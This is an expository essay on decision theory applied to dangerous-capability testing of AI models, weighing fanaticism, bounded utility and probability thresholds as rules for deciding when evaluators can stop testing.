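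Testers need the version of fanaticism that applies to harms, which Russell (2021) calls negative fanaticism in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. On this view, for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite loss y large enough that losing x for certain is better than losing y with probability p.

If losses have no ceiling, expected-loss reasoning implies fanaticism, because a probability p of losing y is worse than a certain loss of x whenever y is greater than x/p. For example, spending $1 billion for certain is better than running a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing more than $10²¹. But fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected-value theory. It requires only that some loss be large enough to make the risk worse, without saying how large, so a person can reject expected-value theory and still be a fanatic. Wilkinson's arguments are meant to persuade people who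 reject expected-value theory too.

### Fifty thousand good trades

The best-known argument starts with a bargain from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Next he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the probability of winning it by 0.999, so it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

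| Trades | Years of life promised | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person will almost certainly die that night, though no single trade looks like the mistake. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that they could have had ten billion happy years with a probability above 99%.

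Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory (their word for fanatical), the whole series of trades is worth making. On a timid theory, at some point even a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. A non-transitive theory violates the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If a theory isn't timid, there is always a next trade worth making, and repeated trades can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

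The same argument works for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe, and they aren't inclined to reject transitivity either. They think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms, since another year of suffering does not seem less bad because many came before it.

Elicitation has the same structure. With a known detection rate of 5%, the evaluators stop after 124 failures if the loss is $1 billion. A loss about 5% larger justifies a 125th attempt, another 5% justifies the next, and so on without a natural stopping point. A timid evaluator has to say that somewhere in this series, a slightly lower chance of averting a disaster means another attempt isn't worth its cost, no matter how much worse the disaster becomes.

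### Wilkinson's defence

Most people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with 1 in a million, and many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, they have little reason to trust their intuitions about one in a billion. This weakens the objection but gives no positive reason to accept fanaticism.

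Wilkinson concedes that someone could simply refuse one of the devil's trades, so he offers further arguments. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that no prize at some small probability ε is better than a certain good v. There are then two possibilities. In the first, a big enough prize at probability ε is better than some smaller certain good. If we multiply all the amounts by the same factor until the smaller good is as large as v, the long shot is no longer better, although only the scale of the choice has changed. In the second, no prize at probability ε is better than even a trivial certain good. Then somewhere between ε and 1 there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The first would be reasonable for dollars, since a rich person gains less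 from another dollar, but he is ranking moral value, and he thinks saving a life is worth as much however many others are alive.

Wilkinson's next argument adapts an old objection to the view that a population's average happiness is what matters. On that view, whether you should have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. He argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar Egyptology objection.

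A small example shows how unrelated events can matter. Russell proves a general result of this kind, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates with happy lives on a distant planet, but it works equally well with money. An evaluator can spend $1 million for certain or accept a 2% risk of losing $99 million. Far away, a disaster that neither choice affects will also cause some damage. It costs nothing in the cases that make up the 2%, and otherwise costs $1 million, $2 million, and so on up to $98 million, each with a probability of 1%. The world's total loss then has these probabilities:

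| Total loss | If the evaluator pays | If the evaluator takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 1% |
| Each whole number of millions from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| $99 million | 1% | 2% |

Paying is better whatever one thinks about risk, because it moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, which means that one option is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of outcome, and more likely to reach some. If a disaster that the evaluator can't affect should not influence the choice, then paying must also be better without that disaster. The same construction works for a one-in-a-billion risk, with a list of about a billion possible amounts of damage, so it leads to fanaticism.

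In this example the distant losses depend on the same chance event as the evaluator's gamble, but Wilkinson's version doesn't require that. Suppose the safe option gives v for certain, the risky one gives a huge V with probability ε, and B is the uncertain value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt. To reach some total u, the safe option needs B to be at least u − v. The risky option reaches u if the gamble pays off or if B is at least u. So the safe option does better only when B falls in the narrow band between u − v and u. If B is spread out widely enough, with fat tails in both directions, then for every u that band contains less probability than the gamble adds, and the risky option dominates. An anti-fanatic who knew exactly what happened in Egypt would deny that the risky option is better, but has to prefer it if uncertain enough about that history.

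The Indology objection concerns what a person would judge after learning more. Suppose the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is less well known, and years of research would resolve the uncertainty. Whatever the researcher discovers, the value of the unaffected past becomes a fixed amount added to both options, and the anti-fanatic will conclude that the risky option is no better. The anti-fanatic can predict this conclusion now, but must judge the risky option better until the research is finished. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and more absurd than fanaticism itself.

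Opponents of fanaticism may also have to accept long shots in practice. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about how much life the universe contains is wide enough for dominance alone to recommend many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and perhaps some with much smaller chances. If Tarsney is right, these gambles would include some of the later attempts in a long search.

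### Russell's objection to the proofs

Russell finds these arguments instructive but unpersuasive, because the general principles that make them attractive contradict fanaticism or each other. The Egyptology argument appeals to what Russell calls separability, the idea that events we can't affect should never matter to a choice. He shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when all that matters is the number of happy lives.

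The proof uses a St. Petersburg game, W, whose prizes are happy lives. Games X and Y have the same odds as W, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8), so W is clearly better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y can be linked by a separate coin flip. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice the result of W, minus one. On tails, they swap roles. Each game still has the right odds, but together they always give twice the result of W. If W gives 8, for example, X and Y give 1 and 15. The two copies of W would therefore have to be better than a pair of games that always gives the same total.

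The Indology objection relies on negative reflection, the principle that if learning the answer to some question would never lead you to judge A better than B, then A isn't better than B now. Russell proves that stochastic dominance and negative reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. If a big enough prize can always make up for a smaller chance, someone can build a gamble that is better than each of its possible results. Suppose there are two independent gambles of this kind, one slightly better than the other. Once the result of the better one is known, it will look no better than the other, whose result is still unknown. The fanatic therefore makes the same kind of predictable reversal that Wilkinson held against the anti-fanatic. This kind of reversal also led Lin, the ticket holder in the previous section, to pay not to hear what her ticket had won.

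Both arguments can be repaired. Russell shows that separability is consistent with dominance if it is restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This restricted principle still implies fanaticism when combined with the assumption that enough improvement in one place can always make up for a loss in another. But Russell asks why anyone should believe the restricted principle, since the reasons for it seem to support the general one just as well. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

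Defenders of fanaticism reply that infinite gambles are strange under any theory, and that the trouble comes from the mathematics of infinite averages. Critics answer that the arguments for the finite principles support the infinite versions equally well, so rejecting the infinite versions weakens the case for the finite ones too. In capability testing, an attempt succeeds or fails and a list of threats is finite, so the principles restricted to finite gambles apply and most of the case for fanaticism still holds. The contradictions become relevant if the tester models the loss as having infinitely many possible sizes with no upper limit.

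One of Russell's models shows how a simple formula that removes fanaticism about benefits can produce extreme fanaticism about losses, which are what the tester cares about. Let n happy lives have the utility −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards zero but never passes it. At any probability short of certainty, some certain gain is then better than a chance of more lives, however many more. But suppose that adding the same known amount to every outcome should never change a ranking, as Wilkinson also assumes. The curve must then keep bending the same way when n is negative, where the formula makes each additional unit of harm twice as bad as the last. Starting from zero, losing one unit for certain is then better than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 30.

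### Making larger threats less credible

The mistake may lie in the probabilities. When Bostrom's mugger first offers ten times the contents of the wallet, Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying. When the offer rises to two thousand times, Pascal sensibly replies that the chance is now much lower. He loses only because he later assigns the same probability to the mugger keeping a promise of any size. If the probability he assigned had fallen faster than the promises grew, no promise would have been large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

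The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a fall in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person can decide the fate of N others, most people cannot be in that position, so anyone's prior chance of being in it should be roughly 1/N. This discount is now called the leverage penalty. Multiplying N lives by a chance of 1/N gives an expected value of one life. The possibility that the mugger is lying lowers that value further, so even five dollars may be too much to pay.

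Yudkowsky later objected that the penalty can require people to reject what looks like overwhelming evidence. If someone seems able to affect 10⁵⁰ people, it takes 50 independent observations, each ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, to cancel the penalty. The penalty is much easier to overcome for most AI harms. A threat to all eight billion people alive requires only about ten such observations, and a developer can see directly that its model has hundreds of millions of users. The leverage penalty is therefore a poor reply to a warning about a pandemic, even though it is a good reply to a threat against 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

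In his original post, Yudkowsky considered a different penalty on hypotheses, one for requiring enormous computations. "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" he asked. The penalty would also favour the theory that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation.

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in 2011 against taking rough estimates of expected value literally. He argued that a very high estimate is often mostly error, so people should shrink it towards what they believed before, and by more when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the prior belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone reports an estimate X whose typical error is as large as X itself. Bayes' theorem then gives a corrected estimate of X/(1 + X²). Past a certain point,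 a larger claim without better evidence therefore leads to a smaller corrected estimate. A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.001.

But this success depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. With the same errors and any prior for a loss, the corrected estimate approaches the prior's average as the claim grows. If that average is infinite, the corrected estimate grows without limit, and the mugger can again win by naming a large enough number. Shrinking therefore protects the evaluator only if the expected loss under the prior is finite.

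### How fast credence must fall

As the previous section showed, if the probability of a loss above x falls as x^(−α), the average loss is finite only when α is greater than 1. Each doubling of the loss contributes 2^(1 − α) times as much to the average as the doubling before. With α = 1.5 the contributions shrink by 29% each time, while with α = 1 they stay the same and their sum is infinite. The popular rule that claims of larger harm deserve "proportionately" lower credence gives exactly α = 1, which isn't enough, because doubling the harm has to cut the probability by more than half.

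Even with an exponent above 1, the decision may depend on very unlikely outcomes. With a minimum loss of $1 billion and an exponent of 2, losses above $100 billion contribute 1% of the average loss. With an exponent of 1.5, that 1% comes from losses above $10 trillion. With an exponent of 1.1, it comes from losses above $10²⁹, which is more than everything on Earth is worth, so the search is finite but still depends partly on disasters that can't happen.

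What could justify a particular exponent for AI, without past disasters to estimate it from? One source might be the way the damage grows. Take the earlier case of an infection or a self-copying program that keeps doubling, and suppose that defenders have the same chance h of stopping it in each doubling period. The damage passes k doublings with probability (1 − h)ᵏ, which is a power law with the exponent

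α = −log₂(1 − h).

The exponent is above 1 exactly when h, the chance that defenders stop the growth in each doubling period, is above 50%. With h = 60% it is 1.3, and with h = 40% it is 0.7. Evaluators could learn something about h from containment exercises, or from how quickly defenders stopped ordinary worms and outbreaks. The weak point is the assumption that h stays constant. A large outbreak may overwhelm the defenders or bring many more of them into action, and nobody has seen one caused by an AI model.

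Choosing an exponent because it makes the search end is circular, since it treats the wish for a finite answer as evidence about how dangerous the world is. Yudkowsky noticed this problem in his own reaction to the mugging. He was sure that the mugger should not win, but couldn't name the standard by which he judged the calculation wrong. Basing the exponent on h avoids the circularity if the evaluators are prepared to accept whatever they find, even that h is 40% and their expected loss has no finite value.

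Uncertainty about the exponent makes this harder. If evaluators give even a 1% probability to an exponent of 0.9, their overall expected loss is infinite. It can be infinite even if they are certain that the exponent exceeds 1. For example, if every value between 1 and 2 is equally likely, values just above 1 contribute enough to make the average infinite. Starting the range at 1.01 instead lowers the average to about $5.6 billion, but that finite answer depends on ruling out exponents between 1 and 1.01, which no realistic amount of data could do.

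A penalty on credence doesn't refute fanaticism. It implies that the fanatic's gambles rarely arise, but leaves open what to do if good evidence supports one.

### What each side owes the tester

A fanatic keeps testing as long as the possible loss is large enough to justify the next attempt. If the possible loss has no limit, the search goes on indefinitely unless the evaluators can defend an exponent above 1. Where reliable precautions are available, the fanatic takes those instead and finds it very hard to drop them, because a large enough loss justifies them however small the probability of danger. The same reasoning applies to the harm from withholding a useful model, so the fanatic's policy may depend on which of two barely credible disasters seems slightly more likely.

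Denying transitivity leaves the evaluator without a stopping point. The evaluator can then agree that each attempt is better than stopping just before it and still think that 5,000 attempts are worse than 124, but for any plan, some other plan looks better.

An anti-fanatic can stop testing earlier than the expected-loss rule allows, but has to justify the stopping point. Take a loss of $1 quadrillion and a known detection rate of 5%, for which the rule requires 393 attempts. An evaluator who stops after 300 failures turns down an attempt that costs $10,000 and saves $1.15 million on average, because its chance of averting the loss is only about 1 in 870 million. The 300th attempt, which the evaluator did make, had a chance about 5% higher. To defend stopping there, the evaluator needs a principle that separates the two attempts, such as a limit on how bad a loss can be or a probability too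 small to count. Being fairly sure that fanaticism is wrong isn't enough. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who handle doubts about values by maximising expected value must themselves be reckless if they give recklessness any credence.

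## Putting a ceiling on the loss

To justify ending tests, an evaluator can argue that the loss from a missed capability has an upper limit. The limit may be factual, for instance because there are only so many people to kill. It may also be evaluative, which is what bounded utility means. Each further death then makes the outcome worse, but by less and less, and the total loss never exceeds a fixed amount.

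### A factual ceiling

Suppose the worst possible outcome is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The ceiling on the loss is then $8 × 10¹⁶. Suppose also that missing the capability would cause this loss, and that the developer releases the model if the search finds nothing. If the detection rate is known to be 5%, the evaluators need 478 attempts, at a cost of $4.8 million. If the rate is unknown and all values are equally likely, they need about 943,000 attempts, which would cost $9.4 billion and take 26 years at 100 attempts a day.

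The ceiling makes the search finite, but the search can still be long. In the uniform case, if precautions cost $1 billion, the developer should take them at once, because the loss is far above the $225 trillion beyond which testing is no longer worthwhile. The long search makes sense only if precautions cost more than about $19 billion, as they might if the developer had to withhold a leading model for a long time.

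These figures assume that any missed capability kills everyone. A ceiling helps much more when it cuts off the end of a fat tail. Take the power-law losses used earlier, with a minimum of $1 billion, and count every loss above the ceiling as equal to it:

| Tail index | Average loss, no ceiling | Average loss, ceiling of $8 × 10¹⁶ | Attempts with the ceiling (uniform rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $3 billion | 182 |
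| 1.1 | $11 billion | $9.4 billion | 322 |
| 1 | Infinite | $19.2 billion | 461 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | $17.9 trillion | 14,100 |

With an index of 1, a search that would never end without a ceiling ends after 461 attempts with one. Raising the ceiling a millionfold adds only 144 attempts, so its exact position hardly matters. Similarly, the St. Petersburg game is worth only about $57 if the casino can pay out at most $8 × 10¹⁶. With an index of 0.5, however, raising the ceiling a millionfold lengthens the search from 14,100 attempts to 446,000, so evaluators who suspect a tail that fat need to know where the ceiling is.

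### Who counts, and at what price

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in effect values their life at $10 million. Very few people could pay that sum, and the world's 8 billion people together couldn't, because the total is about 700 years of world output. Multiplying the figure by the world's population therefore gives a moral weight, which nobody can check against what people would give up. With the uniform rate, the test requires 298,000 attempts at $1 million per life and 3 million at $100 million. With a known 5% rate, the same hundredfold change adds only about 90 attempts.

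Counting future generations makes a much larger difference. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people throughout, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length are to come. At $10 million each, extinction would be a loss of $10²³. The known rate then requires 752 attempts, while the uniform rate requires about 1.05 billion, costing $10.5 trillion. The paper also estimates 10⁵² lives for a future in which most minds run on computers. With that ceiling, the uniform rate would require more attempts than any conceivable testing programme could make.

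These are possible numbers of future lives, and the expected number may be far lower. Bostrom's smaller estimate amounts to 10 million new lives a year for a billion years. If humanity has a 1% chance each year of ending for a reason unrelated to the model, the expected number of future lives is only about 1 billion. Adding them to the people alive today lengthens the search from 943,000 attempts to 1 million. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the search takes 3.5 million attempts. The ceiling thus depends heavily on how safe humanity would be if this model were harmless.

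Being almost sure that the loss has a low ceiling isn't enough. If evaluators are 99% confident that only present people count, but give a 1% probability to a loss of $10²³, their expected loss from extinction is about $10²¹, and they need 105 million attempts before they can stop testing.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey relied on a factual ceiling when he dismissed the St. Petersburg game. Nobody has an unlimited bank, he argued, so anyone who offers the game is lying. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that even without guaranteed payment, the game's expected value is infinite if the chance of payment falls slowly enough as the prize grows, and that Jeffrey gave no reason to think it falls faster. Goodsell also doubts that anyone should believe something about the physical universe because it would make decision theory tidier. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast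 Value*, makes a similar point about population. Some cosmologists think the universe may be infinite, and a theory of rational choice should not depend on their being wrong.

### What laws and developers count as catastrophic

Legislators' and AI companies' definitions of catastrophic harm set a minimum loss, so they don't provide a ceiling. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's wording.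 The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

All of these figures are minimums. California's definition sets no maximum, so an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 8 billion both meet it. Evaluators who enter California's $1 billion as the loss get the 124 attempts of the original example, or 104 with a uniform rate. That is roughly the least effort that a catastrophe under the definition could justify. SB 53 caps civil penalties for breaking the act's rules at $1 million per violation, but it doesn't cap the loss from a catastrophe. A developer who treated $1 million as the whole loss would make no attempts at the 5% rate, because the first would save $5,000 and cost $10,000.

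The definitions imply a rough dollar value for a death or serious injury. If the two halves of each definition describe equally serious harm, that value is about $20 million in California's definition and $10 million in New York's original bill. OpenAI's wording suggests a figure nearer $100 million. At these values, the death of everyone alive would justify between 943,000 and 3 million attempts under the uniform rate. The drafters probably did not intend the figures to be used this way.

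### Why the standard axioms require a bound

The evaluative ceiling has a more theoretical source. Expected utility theory usually rests on axioms, conditions that rational preferences supposedly meet. The best-known system, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, includes an axiom called continuity. Suppose that losing nothing is better than losing $1 million, which is better than some terrible gamble Z. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of Z, with no loss otherwise, is better than losing $1 million for certain.

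Kosonen explains why continuity rules out unbounded utility. If there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, Z can be a St. Petersburg disaster, which has infinite expected loss. Any chance of Z, however small, is then worse than losing $1 million, so continuity fails.

Leonard Savage's system leads to the same result for a different reason. As Goodsell describes it, one of Savage's axioms requires a gamble's value to lie between the values of its possible outcomes. A St. Petersburg disaster violates this axiom because it is worse than every one of its possible outcomes.

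Another argument for a ceiling comes from betting. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that people with unbounded utility will accept an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a simple case, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first bet loses 1 unit if this takes one toss and wins 3 if it takes two. The second loses 4 if it takes two tosses and wins 9 if it takes three. The third loses 10 if it takes three tosses and wins 21 if it takes four, and the pattern continues. Each bet has a positive expected value (+¼, +⅛, +1/16 and so on), yet someone who accepts them all loses exactly 1 unit however many tosses it takes. If utility is bounded, the series can't continue forever, because the stakes would eventually exceed the bound.

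All of these arguments depend on either a gamble with infinitely many outcomes or infinitely many bets. Anyone who stops after a finite number of McGee's bets still has a positive expected gain. An evaluator with a finite list of threats, each with a finite loss, will never violate continuity, however large those losses are. The axioms therefore give this evaluator no reason to discount the largest threat.

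People who want to allow infinite gambles can change the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded*, another forum post, revises Savage's system so that outcomes can be unboundedly good or bad. The revised system admits the St. Petersburg game as a special case with infinite utility, and excludes from the start games whose payoffs alternate in sign. Goodsell keeps as many of the orthodox principles as he can and proves that the resulting theories are consistent. Russell and Isaacs defend a middle position, a condition that rules out any endless series in which each prospect is at least twice as bad as the last. Their condition still permits a single outcome that is infinitely worse than the others, so it would not help an evaluator who counts extinction as an infinite loss.

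### A bounded measure of loss

Expected loss is sure to stay finite only if the loss function has an upper limit. It isn't enough for each additional harm to matter less than the last. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, which brings the fair price of the St. Petersburg game down to $4. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so larger prizes ($10², $10⁴, $10⁸ and so on) make the expected utility infinite again.

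A simple one for losses is

D(L) = S × L/(S + L),

where L is the loss in dollars and S is the scale, also in dollars. Losses much smaller than S count at almost their full value. A loss equal to S counts as half of S, and no loss can ever count as much as S. The evaluators use the one-more-attempt rule as before, with D(L) in place of L. With a uniform detection rate, the results are:

| Scale S | Attempts if everyone alive would die | Most attempts that any loss can justify | Cost of that maximum |
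|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 3,330 | 3,330 | $33 million |
| $1 quadrillion | 105,000 | 105,000 | $1.05 billion |
| $10¹⁸ | 907,000 | 3.3 million | $33 billion |
| $10²¹ | 943,000 | 105 million | $1.05 trillion |

The search now ends however large anyone claims the loss is, even in the examples with an infinite average. But where it ends depends on the evaluators' choice of S. The Encyclopedia makes the same observation about the coin game. The game is worth $6 if a player values any prize above $32 the same as $32, and slightly more than $25 if the cut-off is $17 million.

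Evaluators also cannot work out their own S from how they handle ordinary risks. For a loss of $1 billion, all four scales in the table require 104 attempts. The scales give different answers only for losses far larger than any the evaluators have dealt with, and the function was supposed to replace their judgments about those losses.

### When further deaths hardly count

If S is $1 quadrillion, the deaths of 4 billion people count as a loss of $976 trillion, and the deaths of all 8 billion as $988 trillion. The second 4 billion deaths add only $12 trillion, or about $3,000 each, although a single death in normal times counts as $10 million under the same function. An evaluator who used it would prefer a chance of preventing 1.3 million deaths in an otherwise safe world to an equal chance of saving the last 4 billion people after a catastrophe had killed the rest. Derek Parfit took nearly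 the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

Goodsell supports the objection with an example he credits to McGee and others. Suppose that the total value of happy lives has an upper limit, and that n lives come very close to it. A coin toss decides whether only one person ever lives or 100n people are born. One policy gives the solitary person an extra chocolate bar but, if 100n people are born, lets all except n of them die painlessly as babies. The other policy saves everyone and gives no chocolate. Since n lives are already close to the limit, the other 99n add almost nothing, so the theory ranks the first policy higher, which Goodsell finds ridiculous.

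A defender of bounded utility can answer that the function always ranks an outcome with more deaths as worse. On this view, utility measures how much risk is worth taking for lives, not how much they matter, so someone can care about each life equally and still refuse to let ever-larger numbers of lives outweigh ever-smaller probabilities. This explains what the function is for, but it doesn't make the choice in the chocolate case look any better, because both situations there have a probability of one half.

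The same feature makes evaluators who bound the loss timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, about very large harms. Rejecting fanaticism while keeping transitivity requires accepting timidity, so a defender of the bound has presumably already accepted it.

### Worse for everyone

Kosonen's main objection is to combining bounded utility with the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. She shows that people who combine the two will sometimes prefer an option that gives some people worse prospects and no one better ones. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and no one worse ones.

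Her first case involves one person, Alice. A safe option gives Alice a well-being of 1. A risky option gives her an even chance of ending up slightly below 1 or above it by a slightly larger amount, so her expected well-being is higher. If more well-being is always proportionately better for Alice, the risky option is better for her, and it affects nobody else. But a measure of total value with an upper limit must flatten out somewhere. If it flattens around this level, the possible gain adds less value than the possible loss removes, so the safe option ranks higher.

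For losses, the function is flattest when most people are already dead, so minimising expected disvalue can mean risking extinction to avoid a much smaller loss. Suppose a government must choose between a policy that has a 50% chance of killing all 8 billion people and one that is certain to kill 100 million people chosen at random. With S at $1 quadrillion, the first policy has the lower expected disvalue, at $494 trillion against $500 trillion. Yet each person would have a 50% chance of dying under the first policy and a 1.25% chance under the second.

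Kosonen proves that the conflict remains whatever Alice's own attitude to risk. Suppose that a gamble with equal chances of raising or lowering Alice's well-being by δ is at least as good for her as not gambling. To satisfy the Pareto principle, the overall measure must then never rank the gamble below not gambling, however much well-being everyone else has. So as the others' total well-being rises in steps of δ, each step must add at least as much value as the one before. After n steps, the value has risen by at least n times the first increase, so it has no upper limit. If not gambling is at least as good for Alice as gambling, a parallel argument shows that the value can have no lower limit.

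This result counts against combining bounded utility with the total view, and a defender of bounded utility can give up the latter. If individual well-being is bounded, average well-being is bounded too, so a person who judges populations by their average doesn't need to apply any flattening. But the average view has a well-known problem, which is that adding a few people with miserable lives can be better than adding many people whose lives are good but below average. Kosonen also argues that ignoring small probabilities violates ex ante Pareto too, and she cites a proof by Goodsell that creates difficulties for many moral theories if a single person's well-being has no limit. So her result doesn't show that an evaluator should prefer a probability threshold to a ceiling. The extinction example is still a serious objection to a low S, since few governments could defend a policy that makes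 every citizen forty times as likely to die.

### The influence of the distant past

A bounded evaluator also has to decide which harms go into the function. If it covers all the harm in history, the right amount of testing depends on how much people suffered long ago, as in the Egyptology objection, and discovering a forgotten plague would be a reason to test more. If 10 billion people died prematurely in the past and each death counts as $10 million, then with S at $1 quadrillion, the search for a capability that could kill everyone alive grows from 105,000 attempts to 704,000. The past deaths make every new loss count for less, but they reduce the weight of an attempt's small cost by a much larger factor than the weight of the catastrophe.

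Kosonen describes a similar case involving benefits. One option creates many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely. The other creates a few happy lives if the past was mediocre, which is unlikely. A bounded theory can prefer the second, because in a world with a great past, value is already close to its limit, so even many more lives add little.

The obvious remedy is to apply the function only to the harm that the current decision could cause. History then no longer affects the result, but the way decisions are counted does. With S at $1 quadrillion, a single decision that could kill 8 billion people counts as a potential loss of $988 trillion. Two separate decisions that could each kill 4 billion count as a total potential loss of $1,951 trillion. A company could therefore almost halve the calculated loss by evaluating two models together.

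### A higher limit

Most of these problems shrink if the limit is far above any loss that could realistically occur. With S at $10¹⁸, the second 4 billion deaths count 93% as much as the first. A 50% risk of extinction no longer counts as better than the certain loss of 100 million people. It counts as better only when the certain loss is more than about 3.85 billion. Past deaths also have less influence, as long as they number in the billions.

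But a cap that high restrains very little. *Tiny probabilities of great value* warns that bounded utility can still give verdicts that seem fanatical if the cap is high enough. With S at $10¹⁸, an evaluator should be willing to spend almost $1 billion to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a sufficiently enormous loss. With S at $1 quadrillion, the same chance can justify spending at most $1 million, but the last 4 billion lives are then valued at $3,000 each.

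## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Evaluators could ignore probabilities below a threshold instead of putting a ceiling on the loss. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. In a letter that Kosonen quotes, he wrote that cases with a very small probability must be "neglected and counted for nulls". The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever the stakes, and then maximise expected utility over what remains. He warns that otherwise they can needlessly end up poor and "on death's door", because long shots nearly always lose.

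Under this stopping rule, testers choose a probability threshold t and test until the residual probability falls below it. If t is one in a million, the running example needs 227 failed attempts when the detection rate is known to be 5%, and about 111,000 when all rates are equally likely. These numbers are the same for a loss of $1 billion, the death of everyone alive, or a fat-tailed loss with an infinite average, so testers don't have to estimate the worst case.

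The search is finite but may still be too long to carry out. If detection rates follow the Beta distribution with a = 0.5, reaching a threshold of one in a million takes about 10 billion attempts. With a = 0.1, the shape that AISI's cybersecurity figures roughly suggested, it takes more than 10⁵⁰.

Testing all the way down to t also makes no sense for modest losses. For a $1 billion loss and a uniform rate, evaluators would spend $1.1 billion to avert an expected loss of $100 million. Monton's own version avoids this because evaluators who follow it still weigh costs against benefits above the threshold. They stop at the point set by the expected-loss rule or when the residual probability reaches t, whichever comes first. For a loss of $1 billion, they still make 124 attempts at the known rate and 104 at the uniform one. The threshold changes the stopping point only for larger losses. At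 $1 quadrillion and a 5% rate, they stop after 227 attempts instead of 393, even though the next attempt would cost $10,000 and save about $49 million on average.

### What a run of failures rules out

A related statistical rule gives the number of failed trials needed to exclude a given success rate. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this drops to 5%, a tester who has seen only failures can exclude a success rate of p or more with 95% confidence. That takes roughly 3/p trials, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 failures, and excluding 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A hundred failures exclude only rates above about 3%.

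Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn the claim that a model lacks a capability into a formal test of this kind. They set a threshold for the success rate and ask when a given number of trials and successes justifies concluding that the true rate is below it. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

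They also derive a sequential test. After each trial, it compares how probable the results so far would be under a high and a low success rate, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. If the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. The method can't shorten the run of 2,995 failures, because any test that clears a model after a shorter run of failures will wrongly clear one with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 more than 5% of the time. The saving must be relative to larger fixed tests that allow a few chance successes. For instance, a fixed test that clears a model despite two successes needs about 6,300 trials.

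Testing for several capabilities raises the required number of failures again. If evaluators test for 20 capabilities and accept a 5% error for each, the chance of at least one wrong clearance can reach 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out two corrections for this. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, so evaluators need 5,989 failures to clear each capability instead of 2,995.

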